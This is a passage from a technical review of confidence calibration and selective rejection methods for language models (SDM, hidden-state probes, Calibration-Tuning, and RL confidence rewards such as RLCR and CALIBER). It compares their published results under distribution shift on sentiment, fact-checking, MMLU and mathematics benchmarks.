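| Conformal, prompted | 96 / 89 | 85 / 77 | 89 / 50 | 95 / 96 | 77 / 77 | 90 / 34 |
| Softmax, trained | 99 / 84 | 85 / 9 | 87 / 41 | 99 / 87 | 87 / 10 | 89 / 42 |
| Temperature scaling, trained | 99 / 83 | 87 / 7 | 88 / 36 | 99 / 84 | 91 / 6 | 91 / 39 |
| Conformal, trained | 98 / 90 | 68 / 32 | 79 / 52 | 99 / 91 | 77 / 32 | 83 / 59 |
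| Bayesian last layer | 99 / 82 | 94 / 7 | 88 / 38 | 99 / 87 | 96 / 12 | 94 / 35 |
| SDM region | 99 / 68 | 100 / 1 | 100 / 12 | 99 / 74 | 95 / 2 | none / 0 |

On the reviews, SDM rejected more inputs than the other trained methods without any benefit. All the trained methods were right at least 98% of the time for each class, but SDM admitted 10 to 22 percentage points fewer reviews.

On the shifted sets, every method except SDM fell well short of the target for at least one true class or verdict. SDM missed the target only with Mixtral on tweets, by a fraction of a point. Temperature scaling raised accuracy by at most 6 points over plain softmax and admitted fewer answers. The conformal methods did worst among the trained methods, but their guarantee does not cover accuracy on single-label sets.

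Some failures don't show up in the averages. With Mixtral, the Bayesian layer labelled 96% of the admitted tweets correctly, but only 79% of those it labelled negative were actually negative. With Phi-3.5, it correctly labelled 35% of the admitted false statements.

SDM avoided these failures largely by rejecting nearly all inputs. With Phi-3.5, it admitted about 1% of 4,750 tweets, or roughly 50, and classified all of them correctly. Each class contributed fewer than 48 tweets, too few to show an accuracy of 95%, which would take 59 cases without an error. With Mixtral, it classified 94.87% of the admitted negative tweets correctly, which corresponds to 37 of 39. This is just under the target, but one fewer error would have raised the accuracy to 97.4%.

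The classifier beneath SDM was much more accurate than these admitted shares suggest. Without any rejection, the SDM layer on Phi-3.5 labelled 88% of the tweets correctly, compared with 59% for the ordinary trained layer. A softmax threshold of 0.95 on the SDM layer's logits admitted 87% of the tweets, and 91% of those were labelled correctly. A user who can tolerate a 9% error rate would get about 4,100 answers this way, instead of the 50 that SDM admitted.

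A plain threshold on the SDM score, without the region search, also sometimes worked better. With Mixtral, it admitted 8% of the tweets, four times as many as the region did, and was right at least 96% of the time for every class. It was less accurate on the statements. With Mixtral, it labelled only 88% of the admitted false statements correctly. With Phi-3.5, its "false" verdicts were right 75% of the time, although there were only a handful of them.

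The statements also provide the clearest evidence against the region itself. With Phi-3.5, it admitted only the 29 true statements that an earlier section showed to be weak statistical evidence. With Mixtral, it rejected all 245. At the 94% target, it admitted 19% of them, and 96% of the verdicts on those were right, but only 80% of the "false" verdicts were, which the rounded rates suggest was 8 out of 10. A system with a true accuracy of 95% would get 8 or fewer right out of 10 about 9% of the time, so this result is weak evidence of a fault and no evidence of reliability.

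With Mixtral, the "generative" variant of the Bayesian layer did better than SDM on tweets. It admitted 19% of them and got 97% of those right, though only 93% of the negative ones. SDM admitted 2% and got 95% of those right. With Phi-3.5, the same variant admitted 43% of the tweets and got only 68% of those right. It was accurate on both models' source data, so a developer with no target labels could not have known which result to expect. The best argument for SDM is that its accuracy on the answers it admitted varied much less between models.

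### Shuffled text

Because the labels of shuffled text are doubtful, the table gives only the admitted share in per cent, with Phi-3.5 first and Mixtral second.

| Method | Shuffled reviews | Shuffled tweets | Shuffled statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax, prompted | 95 / 98 | 97 / 99 | 99 / 100 |
| Softmax, trained | 25 / 43 | 4 / 7 | 24 / 13 |
| Temperature scaling, trained | 21 / 37 | 3 / 4 | 19 / 9 |
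| Conformal, trained | 48 / 58 | 26 / 32 | 38 / 40 |
| Bayesian last layer | 18 / 36 | 4 / 2 | 21 / 14 |
| SDM region | under 1 / 0 | under 1 / under 1 | 0 / 0 |

SDM rejected the scrambled statements, but the trained softmax layer on Phi-3.5 admitted a quarter of them and classified four fifths of those as "true".

The case for rejecting the shuffled reviews is less clear. The same kind of layer admitted 25% of them and classified 97% of those correctly by their original labels, because individual words often reveal the sentiment. Someone sorting badly transcribed customer comments might want those answers, but SDM would withhold almost all of them.

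### GPT-4o on MMLU and MMLU-Pro

Schmaltz tested an earlier version of the method on GPT-4o in the 2025 preprint that also supplied the four-option subset of MMLU-Pro. GPT-4o's hidden vectors are not public, so the SDM layer's input was only seven numbers. Three were the average token probabilities of the answer letter, a stated confidence and a short explanation. The other four represented the answer options, with the stated confidence for the chosen option and zero for the rest. The earlier version also lowers its estimates to account for small numbers of comparable calibration examples and for differences between training runs.

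The other two methods admitted an answer if its probability, or its stated confidence, was at least 0.95.

| Method | MMLU: right / admitted | Four-option MMLU-Pro: right / admitted |
|---|---|---|
| No rejection | 83.2% / 100% | 64.8% / 100% |
| Answer probability | 92.1% / 74% | 87.0% / 51% |
| Stated confidence | 95.3% / 35% | 85.7% / 16% |
| SDM | 95.7% / 38% | 95.8% / 22% |

SDM's strongest result is that accuracy on the admitted answers stayed the same on the harder questions, while the admitted share fell. The 22% is about 1,190 answers, so the margin of error is roughly one point. On MMLU-Pro, SDM admitted more answers than stated confidence did and was right more often, so strictness alone does not explain its advantage.

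The advantage may not have come from similarity and distance. The SDM layer learned from a pool of 102,000 labelled questions, while the other two methods used GPT-4o's numbers without recalibration. The preprint does not test whether a developer with the same labels could do as well by raising the threshold on the answer probability until it gave 95% on MMLU, or by fitting a logistic regression to the same seven numbers.

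The seven numbers also contain no information about a question's subject or wording, so "unlike the training data" means an unusual combination of confidence scores, not an unusual question. If GPT-4o answered a question on an unfamiliar topic wrongly but with the usual signs of confidence, the SDM layer could not detect this.

The pool included 29 four-option questions from MMLU-Pro, so the target was not entirely unseen, but they made up 0.03% of the pool and probably had little effect. The SDM layer also changed some answers. With no inputs rejected, this raised accuracy on MMLU-Pro from 64.8% to 68.3%. The layer added no knowledge about the questions, so the gain presumably came from patterns in the answer letters or from failed responses.

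As an earlier section described, SDM admitted five of GPT-4o's computer science answers that the answer key marked wrong, and the key itself was wrong in four of those cases. The true accuracy may therefore be above 95.8%. But correcting the key would probably raise the other two methods' accuracy too, since they also admit confident answers.

The preprint contains an earlier round of the sentiment and statement tests, with different underlying models, in which SDM again admitted very few inputs and was accurate on those it admitted. SDM rejected all 4,750 tweets, while a trained softmax layer admitted 46% and got 86% of those right. SDM admitted 13% of the statements, all of them true, and labelled them all correctly.

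### How much weight the comparison can bear

None of these tests compares the methods when they admit the same share of inputs. With Phi-3.5, the trained softmax layer admitted 9% of tweets and SDM admitted 1%. The softmax layer might also have reached 95% accuracy if its threshold had been high enough to admit only the most confident 1%. A developer who is considering SDM should make this comparison first, since raising a threshold takes much less memory and compute than storing and searching the training vectors.

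The results also come from one selected training run for each model and task. In the *Responsible NLP Checklist* (2026) for the conference paper, Schmaltz answers the question about error bars and repeated runs by citing the accuracy measure and a method for estimating sample size. The paper does not report how much the results varied across the ten runs. Between 12% and 19% of the 245 statements were admitted, so a different split could change the figures considerably.

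Schmaltz is the sole author of all these papers and works at Reexpress AI, which develops the method. The code is public, so others can check the results. A comparison by a group with no stake in the method, with baselines tuned as carefully as SDM, would be much stronger evidence.

The later study by Schmaltz is not independent, but it averages each result over six separately trained SDM systems. Phi-3.5 and a small Gemma 4 model put the last three words of a sentence in order, and SDM classified their answers as right or wrong, with a target of 99%. Of the ten models tested, including fine-tuned versions, nine had an admitted share below 10% on ordinary Wikipedia sentences. The share for the same nine fell below 1% when every sentence was 60 words long. The exception was the original Gemma model, which failed the task so often that SDM could confidently mark its answers as wrong.

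Accuracy on the admitted answers was nearly always 99% or more. In one case, where 11% of answers were admitted, it was 94%, and Schmaltz attributes most of the shortfall to two responses that were arguably acceptable.

SDM admitted a larger share in a control from the same study, where it classified a fixed set of correct and scrambled sentences instead of the models' own answers. With eight of the ten models, it admitted between 8% and 55% of the 60-word sentences and made almost no mistakes. SDM can therefore admit a useful share under a shift, at least when the wrong answers are random rearrangements rather than a model's own plausible mistakes.

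SDM also has a practical advantage that does not depend on these comparisons. With each answer, the system can show an editor the training examples nearest to the input. A developer can add newly labelled examples to the stored set without retraining, which changes q and d but not the predicted label. The added examples can even have a label that the classifier cannot predict. If a developer stored neutral tweets, for example, q would stop at the first one, and the system would reject more tweets like them. *Similarity-Distance-Magnitude Activations* proposes this use but does not test it.

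## Training a model or a probe to report confidence

Most of the remedies above adjust probabilities the classifier already produces. A developer can instead use the same labelled source data to train a predictor of whether an answer is right. The predictor can be a probe, which is a small separate classifier that takes the language model's hidden vectors as input, or the language model itself, trained to report a confidence with each answer.

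Unlike rescaling, such a predictor can use more information than the score, so it could learn to give 0.9 to the claims about dates in the first section's example and 0.7 to those about statistics. It would then stay calibrated whatever the mix of the two. But it could also learn patterns that hold only in the source data, so the results on new datasets matter most.

### How a probe works

A transformer computes a hidden vector for every token at every layer. To train a probe on these vectors, the developer

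1. has the model answer several thousand questions and marks each answer right or wrong;
2. saves the hidden vectors from one layer, usually averaged over the tokens of the answer;
3. trains a small classifier, such as a logistic regression, to predict from the averaged vector whether the answer is right;
4. uses the classifier's output as the confidence score for new answers.

The language model's weights don't change, and the probe adds almost no computing time. The developer needs access to the hidden vectors, which rules out most models offered only through an API. SDM also used hidden vectors, but mainly to measure how far an input is from the training data.

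Subramani and colleagues, who proposed the EURO measure of usefulness, also built a probe called ACUTE and presented both at ICML 2026. The probe is a random forest that averages the predictions of 500 decision trees. They tested it on six models, the largest with about 14 billion parameters. On MMLU, averaged over models and subjects, smoothed ECE was 0.17 for the model's own probabilities and 0.07 for the probe. A much simpler method, which replaces each probability with the accuracy of training answers that had similar probabilities, also reached 0.07. Average EURO was 0.72 without adjustment, 0.79 with the simple method and 0.83 with the probe, so the probe separated right answers from wrong ones better than the simple method did, though it was no better calibrated. The main experiments did not move a probe from one task to another, so they show that hidden vectors contain extra information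 but not that it remains useful under a shift.

A probe's performance also depends on which layer it reads. In the ACUTE tests on MMLU, probes improved steadily from layers about 40% of the way through the network to those about 65% of the way through, and hardly changed in later layers.

An earlier probe, MICE, uses all the layers. In *MICE for CATs*, Subramani, Eisner and colleagues (2025) applied the model's output layer to each intermediate layer to get the text the model would have produced had it stopped there. They measured how similar each text was to the final output, and trained a classifier on these similarities and the model's own probability. They expected an answer that forms gradually across the layers to be more reliable than one that changes in the last few.

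The MICE probe was trained on 1,500 tool calls, the commands a model writes to operate other software, and tested on 750 more. With a random forest, it reduced smoothed ECE for three Llama models from 0.18–0.31 to 0.03–0.04. On tools missing from the training data, smoothed ECE was 0.05–0.07, still far below the unadjusted error. Usefulness dropped more on these tools, as measured by a score that gives 1 for carrying out a right call, 0 for rejecting a call and a penalty for carrying out a wrong one. The probe's average for the Llama 3 model fell from 0.144 to 0.096, below the 0.118 achieved by simple recalibration on data that included those tools. The probe stayed ahead of simple recalibration for one of the other two models and fell behind it for the other.

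### From two question sets to four others

CORAL is the most direct test of whether a probe works on new question sets. Miao, Cho and Ungar (2026), in *Correctness-Optimized Residual Activation Lens (CORAL)*, another ICML 2026 paper, trained a probe to predict how wrong each option's probability is. If option j has probability pⱼ, the probe's target is

rⱼ = 1 − pⱼ if option j is right, and −pⱼ if it is wrong

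CORAL shifts the predicted corrections so that they sum to zero, then adds them to the probabilities. It sets any negative results to zero and rescales the rest to sum to 1. Suppose four options have probabilities of 0.60, 0.25, 0.10 and 0.05, and the probe predicts corrections of −0.20, +0.20, 0 and 0. The new probabilities are 0.40, 0.45, 0.10 and 0.05, so the answer changes to the second option, with a confidence of 0.45. CORAL can therefore change accuracy as well as calibration.

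Miao and colleagues used 10,000 questions for training and validation, half from CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge) and half from RACE (reading comprehension). They then applied the probe unchanged to four other multiple-choice sets. The table shows ECE averaged over three 7-billion-parameter models. CCPS is a rival probe, described below.

| Test set | Unadjusted | CORAL | CCPS |
|---|---|---|---|
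| ARC-Challenge (school science) | 0.065 | 0.044 | 0.161 |
| HellaSwag (continuations) | 0.303 | 0.083 | 0.285 |
| OpenBookQA (elementary science) | 0.154 | 0.098 | 0.212 |
| Math-MC (mathematics) | 0.128 | 0.043 | 0.327 |

CORAL lowered the ECE in all twelve combinations of model and test set. Average accuracy also rose, by 14 points on OpenBookQA and 2 points on Math-MC, which may explain some of the improvement in calibration.

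The unadjusted models got 78% of the HellaSwag questions right, so overconfidence alone could have produced an ECE of at most 0.22. The measured ECE was 0.303, so the models were underconfident on many questions. CORAL therefore can't have succeeded there just by lowering confidence, which is a common reason methods look good under shift.

The comparison doesn't include temperature scaling fitted on the same 10,000 questions, so it is unclear how much of the gain depended on hidden vectors. Miao and colleagues say that transfer is weaker when the target needs very different reasoning.

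CORAL's MMLU result comes from a test without distribution shift, since Miao and colleagues trained a second probe on 8,400 of MMLU's test questions and tested it on 2,800 others. The ECE fell from 0.185 to 0.033 for Mistral-7B and from 0.221 to 0.062 for DeepSeek-7B. Readers should not expect the same improvement on MMLU from a probe trained on other question sets.

### When probes fail to transfer

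*Calibrating LLM Confidence by Probing Perturbed Representation Stability* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2025) introduces CCPS, which tests how stable a model's answer is when its hidden vectors are changed. For each token of the answer, the method shifts the last hidden vector in the direction that makes the token less likely, in five steps of increasing size. A small network then uses the changes in the output, such as how large a shift makes another token the most likely, to predict whether the answer is right.

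In the CORAL study, CCPS had a higher ECE than the unadjusted model in nine of the twelve combinations. For DeepSeek-7B on HellaSwag, the ECE rose from 0.295 to 0.594. Testing only on MMLU questions would not have revealed this problem, because CCPS worked well on them, with an ECE of about 0.08 for all three models.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues got much better results. They trained CCPS on a large mixture of question-answering datasets and tested it on MMLU and MMLU-Pro, where its ECE was about 0.06 and 0.045, respectively. The broader training data may explain the difference, but it may also arise because the two research groups each ran the other's method themselves. Varied training data is not enough for good results, because a probe in the style of Azaria and Mitchell failed on MMLU-Pro after training on the same data. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe's ECE was about 0.40 and its AUROC was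 about 0.50, no better than guessing.

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *On Calibration of Large Language Models*, trained linear probes to predict a slightly different target, the share of 100 sampled responses that would be correct. The probes worked reasonably well on new datasets from the same domain, but not consistently on other domains. Even without transfer, the probe was not always the best choice on MMLU. Measured against the share of correct responses, the probe had a better Brier score than recalibrated stated confidence for Olmo-3-7B (0.104 versus 0.128), but a worse one for gpt-oss-20b (0.095 versus 0.080).

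A probe can be calibrated overall and still make more errors on some kinds of problem than on others. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) tested a probe that was calibrated on held-out problems. Wrong answers classed as capability gaps got a score of at least 0.5 more often than those classed as near misses. This is another case of the grouping problem, so the probe will probably be overconfident on a target dataset with a larger share of problems beyond the model's ability.

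### Fine-tuning on graded answers

A developer can also train the language model to judge its own answers. Calibration-Tuning, which Kapoor and colleagues proposed in 2024, starts from the self-check P(True). The developer

1. collects and grades the model's answers to many questions;
2. adds a prompt after each answer that asks whether it is correct;
3. fine-tunes the model, usually through a low-rank adapter, to predict the grade;
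4. uses the probability of "correct" as the confidence score for new answers.

CogCalib, described earlier, changes how a model learns to answer questions. Calibration-Tuning instead teaches the model a second task, predicting whether an answer it has already given is right.

Khanmohammadi and colleagues trained this method on the same mixture of datasets as CCPS and tested both methods on multiple-choice questions. Each cell shows the ECE followed by the AUROC.

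| Model | Calibration-Tuning, MMLU | Calibration-Tuning, MMLU-Pro | CCPS, MMLU | CCPS, MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.107 / 0.628 | 0.215 / 0.573 | 0.065 / 0.771 | 0.045 / 0.679 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 0.121 / 0.648 | 0.204 / 0.566 | 0.063 / 0.816 | 0.042 / 0.740 |
| Mistral-Small-24B | 0.082 / 0.565 | 0.178 / 0.543 | 0.058 / 0.833 | 0.045 / 0.772 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 0.452 / 0.516 | 0.380 / 0.499 | 0.063 / 0.828 | 0.046 / 0.778 |

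This is the best evidence in this group of studies on shift to MMLU and MMLU-Pro, because the training data came from elsewhere. With Calibration-Tuning, the ECE of the first three models roughly doubled from MMLU to the harder MMLU-Pro. Qwen2.5-32B did poorly on both, which looks more like a failed training run than an effect of the shift. These runs come from a paper on a competing method, so they may understate what fine-tuning can do.

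CCPS has a lower ECE on MMLU-Pro than on MMLU, but this could be because MMLU-Pro has more questions per subject. The figures are averages over subjects, and chance alone would give a perfectly calibrated score an ECE of roughly 0.05 on an MMLU subject and 0.03 on an MMLU-Pro subject. Most of CCPS's remaining calibration error may therefore be due to chance. Its AUROC, which sample size does not bias, fell by 5 to 9 points from MMLU to MMLU-Pro.

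### A reward that is highest at the true probability

Reinforcement learning can train a model to state its confidence as a number. For each training question, the model writes several responses, each with reasoning, an answer and a confidence. A program checks the answers and computes a reward for every response, and training makes responses with above-average rewards more likely.

If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, it puts no pressure on the stated number. RLCR, a method that Damani and colleagues introduced in 2025, adds a Brier-type penalty. With a equal to 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q the stated confidence, Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, write its reward as

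reward = a − (q − a)²

Suppose the answer has a true chance p of being right. The penalty is (1 − q)² with probability p and q² otherwise, so on average it is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p)

The second term doesn't depend on q, and the first is zero only when q = p. So the average reward is highest when the stated confidence equals the true chance. Fang and colleagues prove the same for a logarithmic score, which they use in prompts rather than in training.

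Some penalties that look sensible lack this property. The table compares the average squared penalty with the average absolute difference |q − a| when the answer has a 70% chance of being right.

| Stated confidence | Squared penalty | Absolute penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 0.7 | 0.21 | 0.42 |
| 0.9 | 0.25 | 0.34 |
| 1.0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

The absolute penalty is lowest at a confidence of 1, so training with it would produce overconfidence.

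The reward for a right answer is also necessary. With the squared penalty alone, a model could avoid any penalty by deliberately giving wrong answers with a confidence of 0. With both terms, a model whose reported confidence q equals its chance p of being right gets an average reward of p − p(1 − p) = p², which rises with p.

This calculation applies only to the training questions. If a model gets 80% of mathematics problems right and can't distinguish the easy ones from the hard ones, it maximises its reward by learning to report 0.8 on all of them. The reward doesn't determine the confidence it will report on other subjects.

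### From mathematics to general questions

*CALIBER* (June 2026) trains a model to report its confidence twice, before reasoning and after answering. One squared penalty trains the confidence before reasoning to match the share of responses to that question that are correct. Another trains the confidence after answering to match whether that answer is correct. The figures below use only the confidence after answering.

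The study trained models with 7 and 30 billion parameters on about 30,000 mathematics problems with numerical answers. It tested them on new problems of the same kind, on GPQA's science questions, and on the short-answer factual questions in TriviaQA and SimpleQA. Each cell gives the ECE and then the AUROC.

| Model and training | Mathematics | GPQA | TriviaQA | SimpleQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, before training | 0.208 / 0.644 | 0.419 / 0.584 | 0.276 / 0.763 | 0.720 / 0.592 |
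| 7B, correctness only | 0.211 / 0.502 | 0.609 / 0.503 | 0.317 / 0.674 | 0.789 / 0.627 |
| 7B, RLCR | 0.092 / 0.753 | 0.149 / 0.601 | 0.161 / 0.814 | 0.546 / 0.655 |
| 7B, *CALIBER* | 0.028 / 0.806 | 0.093 / 0.585 | 0.082 / 0.809 | 0.296 / 0.669 |
| 30B, before training | 0.137 / 0.609 | 0.248 / 0.626 | 0.298 / 0.597 | 0.887 / 0.583 |
| 30B, correctness only | 0.162 / 0.528 | 0.400 / 0.503 | 0.418 / 0.509 | 0.942 / 0.506 |
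| 30B, RLCR | 0.029 / 0.807 | 0.130 / 0.618 | 0.144 / 0.808 | 0.437 / 0.670 |
| 30B, *CALIBER* | 0.022 / 0.797 | 0.025 / 0.731 | 0.111 / 0.857 | 0.399 / 0.673 |

On every set, training on correctness alone made calibration worse, and both methods with a confidence reward improved it, even on sets far from mathematics. Calibration remained poor on SimpleQA, where the models got about 5% of the questions right and their confidence was still 30 to 40 points too high after *CALIBER* training.

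The source results did not reliably predict the target results. At 30 billion parameters, RLCR and *CALIBER* were almost equal on mathematics, but on GPQA RLCR's error was 0.130 and *CALIBER*'s was 0.025. GPQA has only 198 questions, so the exact size of that difference is uncertain. When the researchers swapped the targets of the two confidence statements, the smaller model's ECE fell slightly on mathematics, from 0.028 to 0.024, but rose on SimpleQA from 0.296 to 0.529.

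A method can have a low calibration error on its source task even when its confidence scores carry no useful information. One rival method, a simplified version of CoCA that states its confidence before reasoning, had an ECE of 0.023 on mathematics for the larger model but an AUROC of 0.508, which is close to chance. Its accuracy plus its ECE was 0.80 on GPQA and TriviaQA and 0.81 on SimpleQA. The model apparently stated a confidence of about 0.8 for nearly every question, which was close to its accuracy on mathematics but not on the other datasets.

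The same sum, which is an upper limit, gives a rough estimate of how *CALIBER* training changed the smaller model's average confidence.

| Test set | Accuracy after training | Confidence before | Confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 0.78 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| TriviaQA | 0.63 | 0.91 | 0.71 |
| GPQA | 0.38 | 0.78 | 0.48 |
| SimpleQA | 0.05 | 0.77 | 0.35 |

Training lowered confidence most on the hardest sets. The untrained model was overconfident by 21 points on mathematics. Subtracting that amount from all its scores would leave it about 7 points overconfident on TriviaQA, 21 on GPQA and 51 on SimpleQA. The trained model in *CALIBER* had errors of 8, 9 and 30 points on these sets. Training therefore did about as well as a uniform cut on TriviaQA and better on GPQA and SimpleQA, the two harder sets.

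### Confidence from two reserved tokens

Fan and colleagues argue that a number written as text is a poor way to report confidence. Models tend to use only a few values, and sampling one of them at random adds noise. In their mathematics tests, a model trained with RLCR gave only 15 different confidence thresholds.

Their method, CREDO, from September 2026, reserves two tokens, one for high and one for low confidence. After the model has written its answer and a short analysis of what could be wrong, the system computes

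confidence = P(high) / [ P(high) + P(low) ]

This score is continuous, so training can reduce its squared error directly, without using a reward. The target is the average of the answer's correctness and the share of correct answers among eight responses to the same question. CREDO had 372 available thresholds on mathematics.

Fan and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on either mathematics or code and tested both versions in both domains. The table gives the ECE on mathematics. Each row uses the same test questions, so the difference between the columns comes from the training data.

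| Method | Trained on mathematics | Trained on code |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 0.199 | 0.335 |
| RLCR | 0.159 | 0.170 |
| DCPO | 0.217 | 0.205 |
| CREDO | 0.094 | 0.117 |

DCPO rewards the answer and the stated number separately. CREDO's 0.094 comes from a single training run, while the other figures are averages over three runs. When RLCR was tested on mathematics, training on code was nearly as good as training on mathematics. On code, however, its ECE was 0.075 after training on code and 0.228 after training on mathematics. Transfer in one direction doesn't reliably predict transfer in the other, as with the adjustments fitted on TruthfulQA and MMLU.

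Fan and colleagues also trained a separate output layer, similar to a probe, to predict correctness for a model that had learned only from right and wrong answers. Within mathematics its ECE was 0.106, nearly as good as CREDO's, but within code it was 0.125, compared with CREDO's 0.052. A developer who can't use reinforcement learning may therefore get much of the benefit from a probe, at least when there is no distribution shift.

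### Ranking or level

A confidence score can still rank right answers above wrong ones under distribution shift, and its average can still match accuracy. The studies disagree on which of these properties is more robust to the shift.

With CCPS, the confidence level stayed calibrated but the ranking got worse. When RLCR was trained on mathematics and tested on code, the level worsened more than the ranking. Its ECE was three times as high as after training on code, while its AUROC was only slightly lower (0.792 instead of 0.815). The results in *CALIBER* differed between its two model sizes. In the smaller model, training lowered the ECE on GPQA from 0.419 to 0.093 but left the AUROC unchanged. In the larger model, AUROC also rose on all three new datasets.

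The level of confidence seems to depend on whether the model can detect that a whole set of questions is hard, which AUROC within that set cannot measure. The ranking of answers by confidence depends on whether the model can distinguish its own right and wrong answers to similar questions. Some of the information needed for ranking is already present before calibration training. When Fan and colleagues replaced the sampled number with a probability-weighted average of the possible digits, the AUROC of the correctness-only model trained on code and tested on mathematics rose from 0.734 to 0.826. Its ECE hardly changed, from 0.335 to 0.311.

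Ranking matters more than level for a developer who can label a few dozen target examples, because a new temperature can correct much of a wrong level but can't restore a lost ranking. Without target labels, level matters as much as ranking, because a threshold of 0.95 is meaningless if the scores are 30 points too high.

None of these studies tests a sentiment classifier or a fact checker that receives evidence. TriviaQA and SimpleQA are the closest to fact checking from memory, but in both, the model writes an answer instead of judging a claim. A probe for a fact checker with a retriever will probably be as overconfident as the readers that Dhuliawala and colleagues tested, unless its training data includes cases in which the retriever found the wrong sentences.
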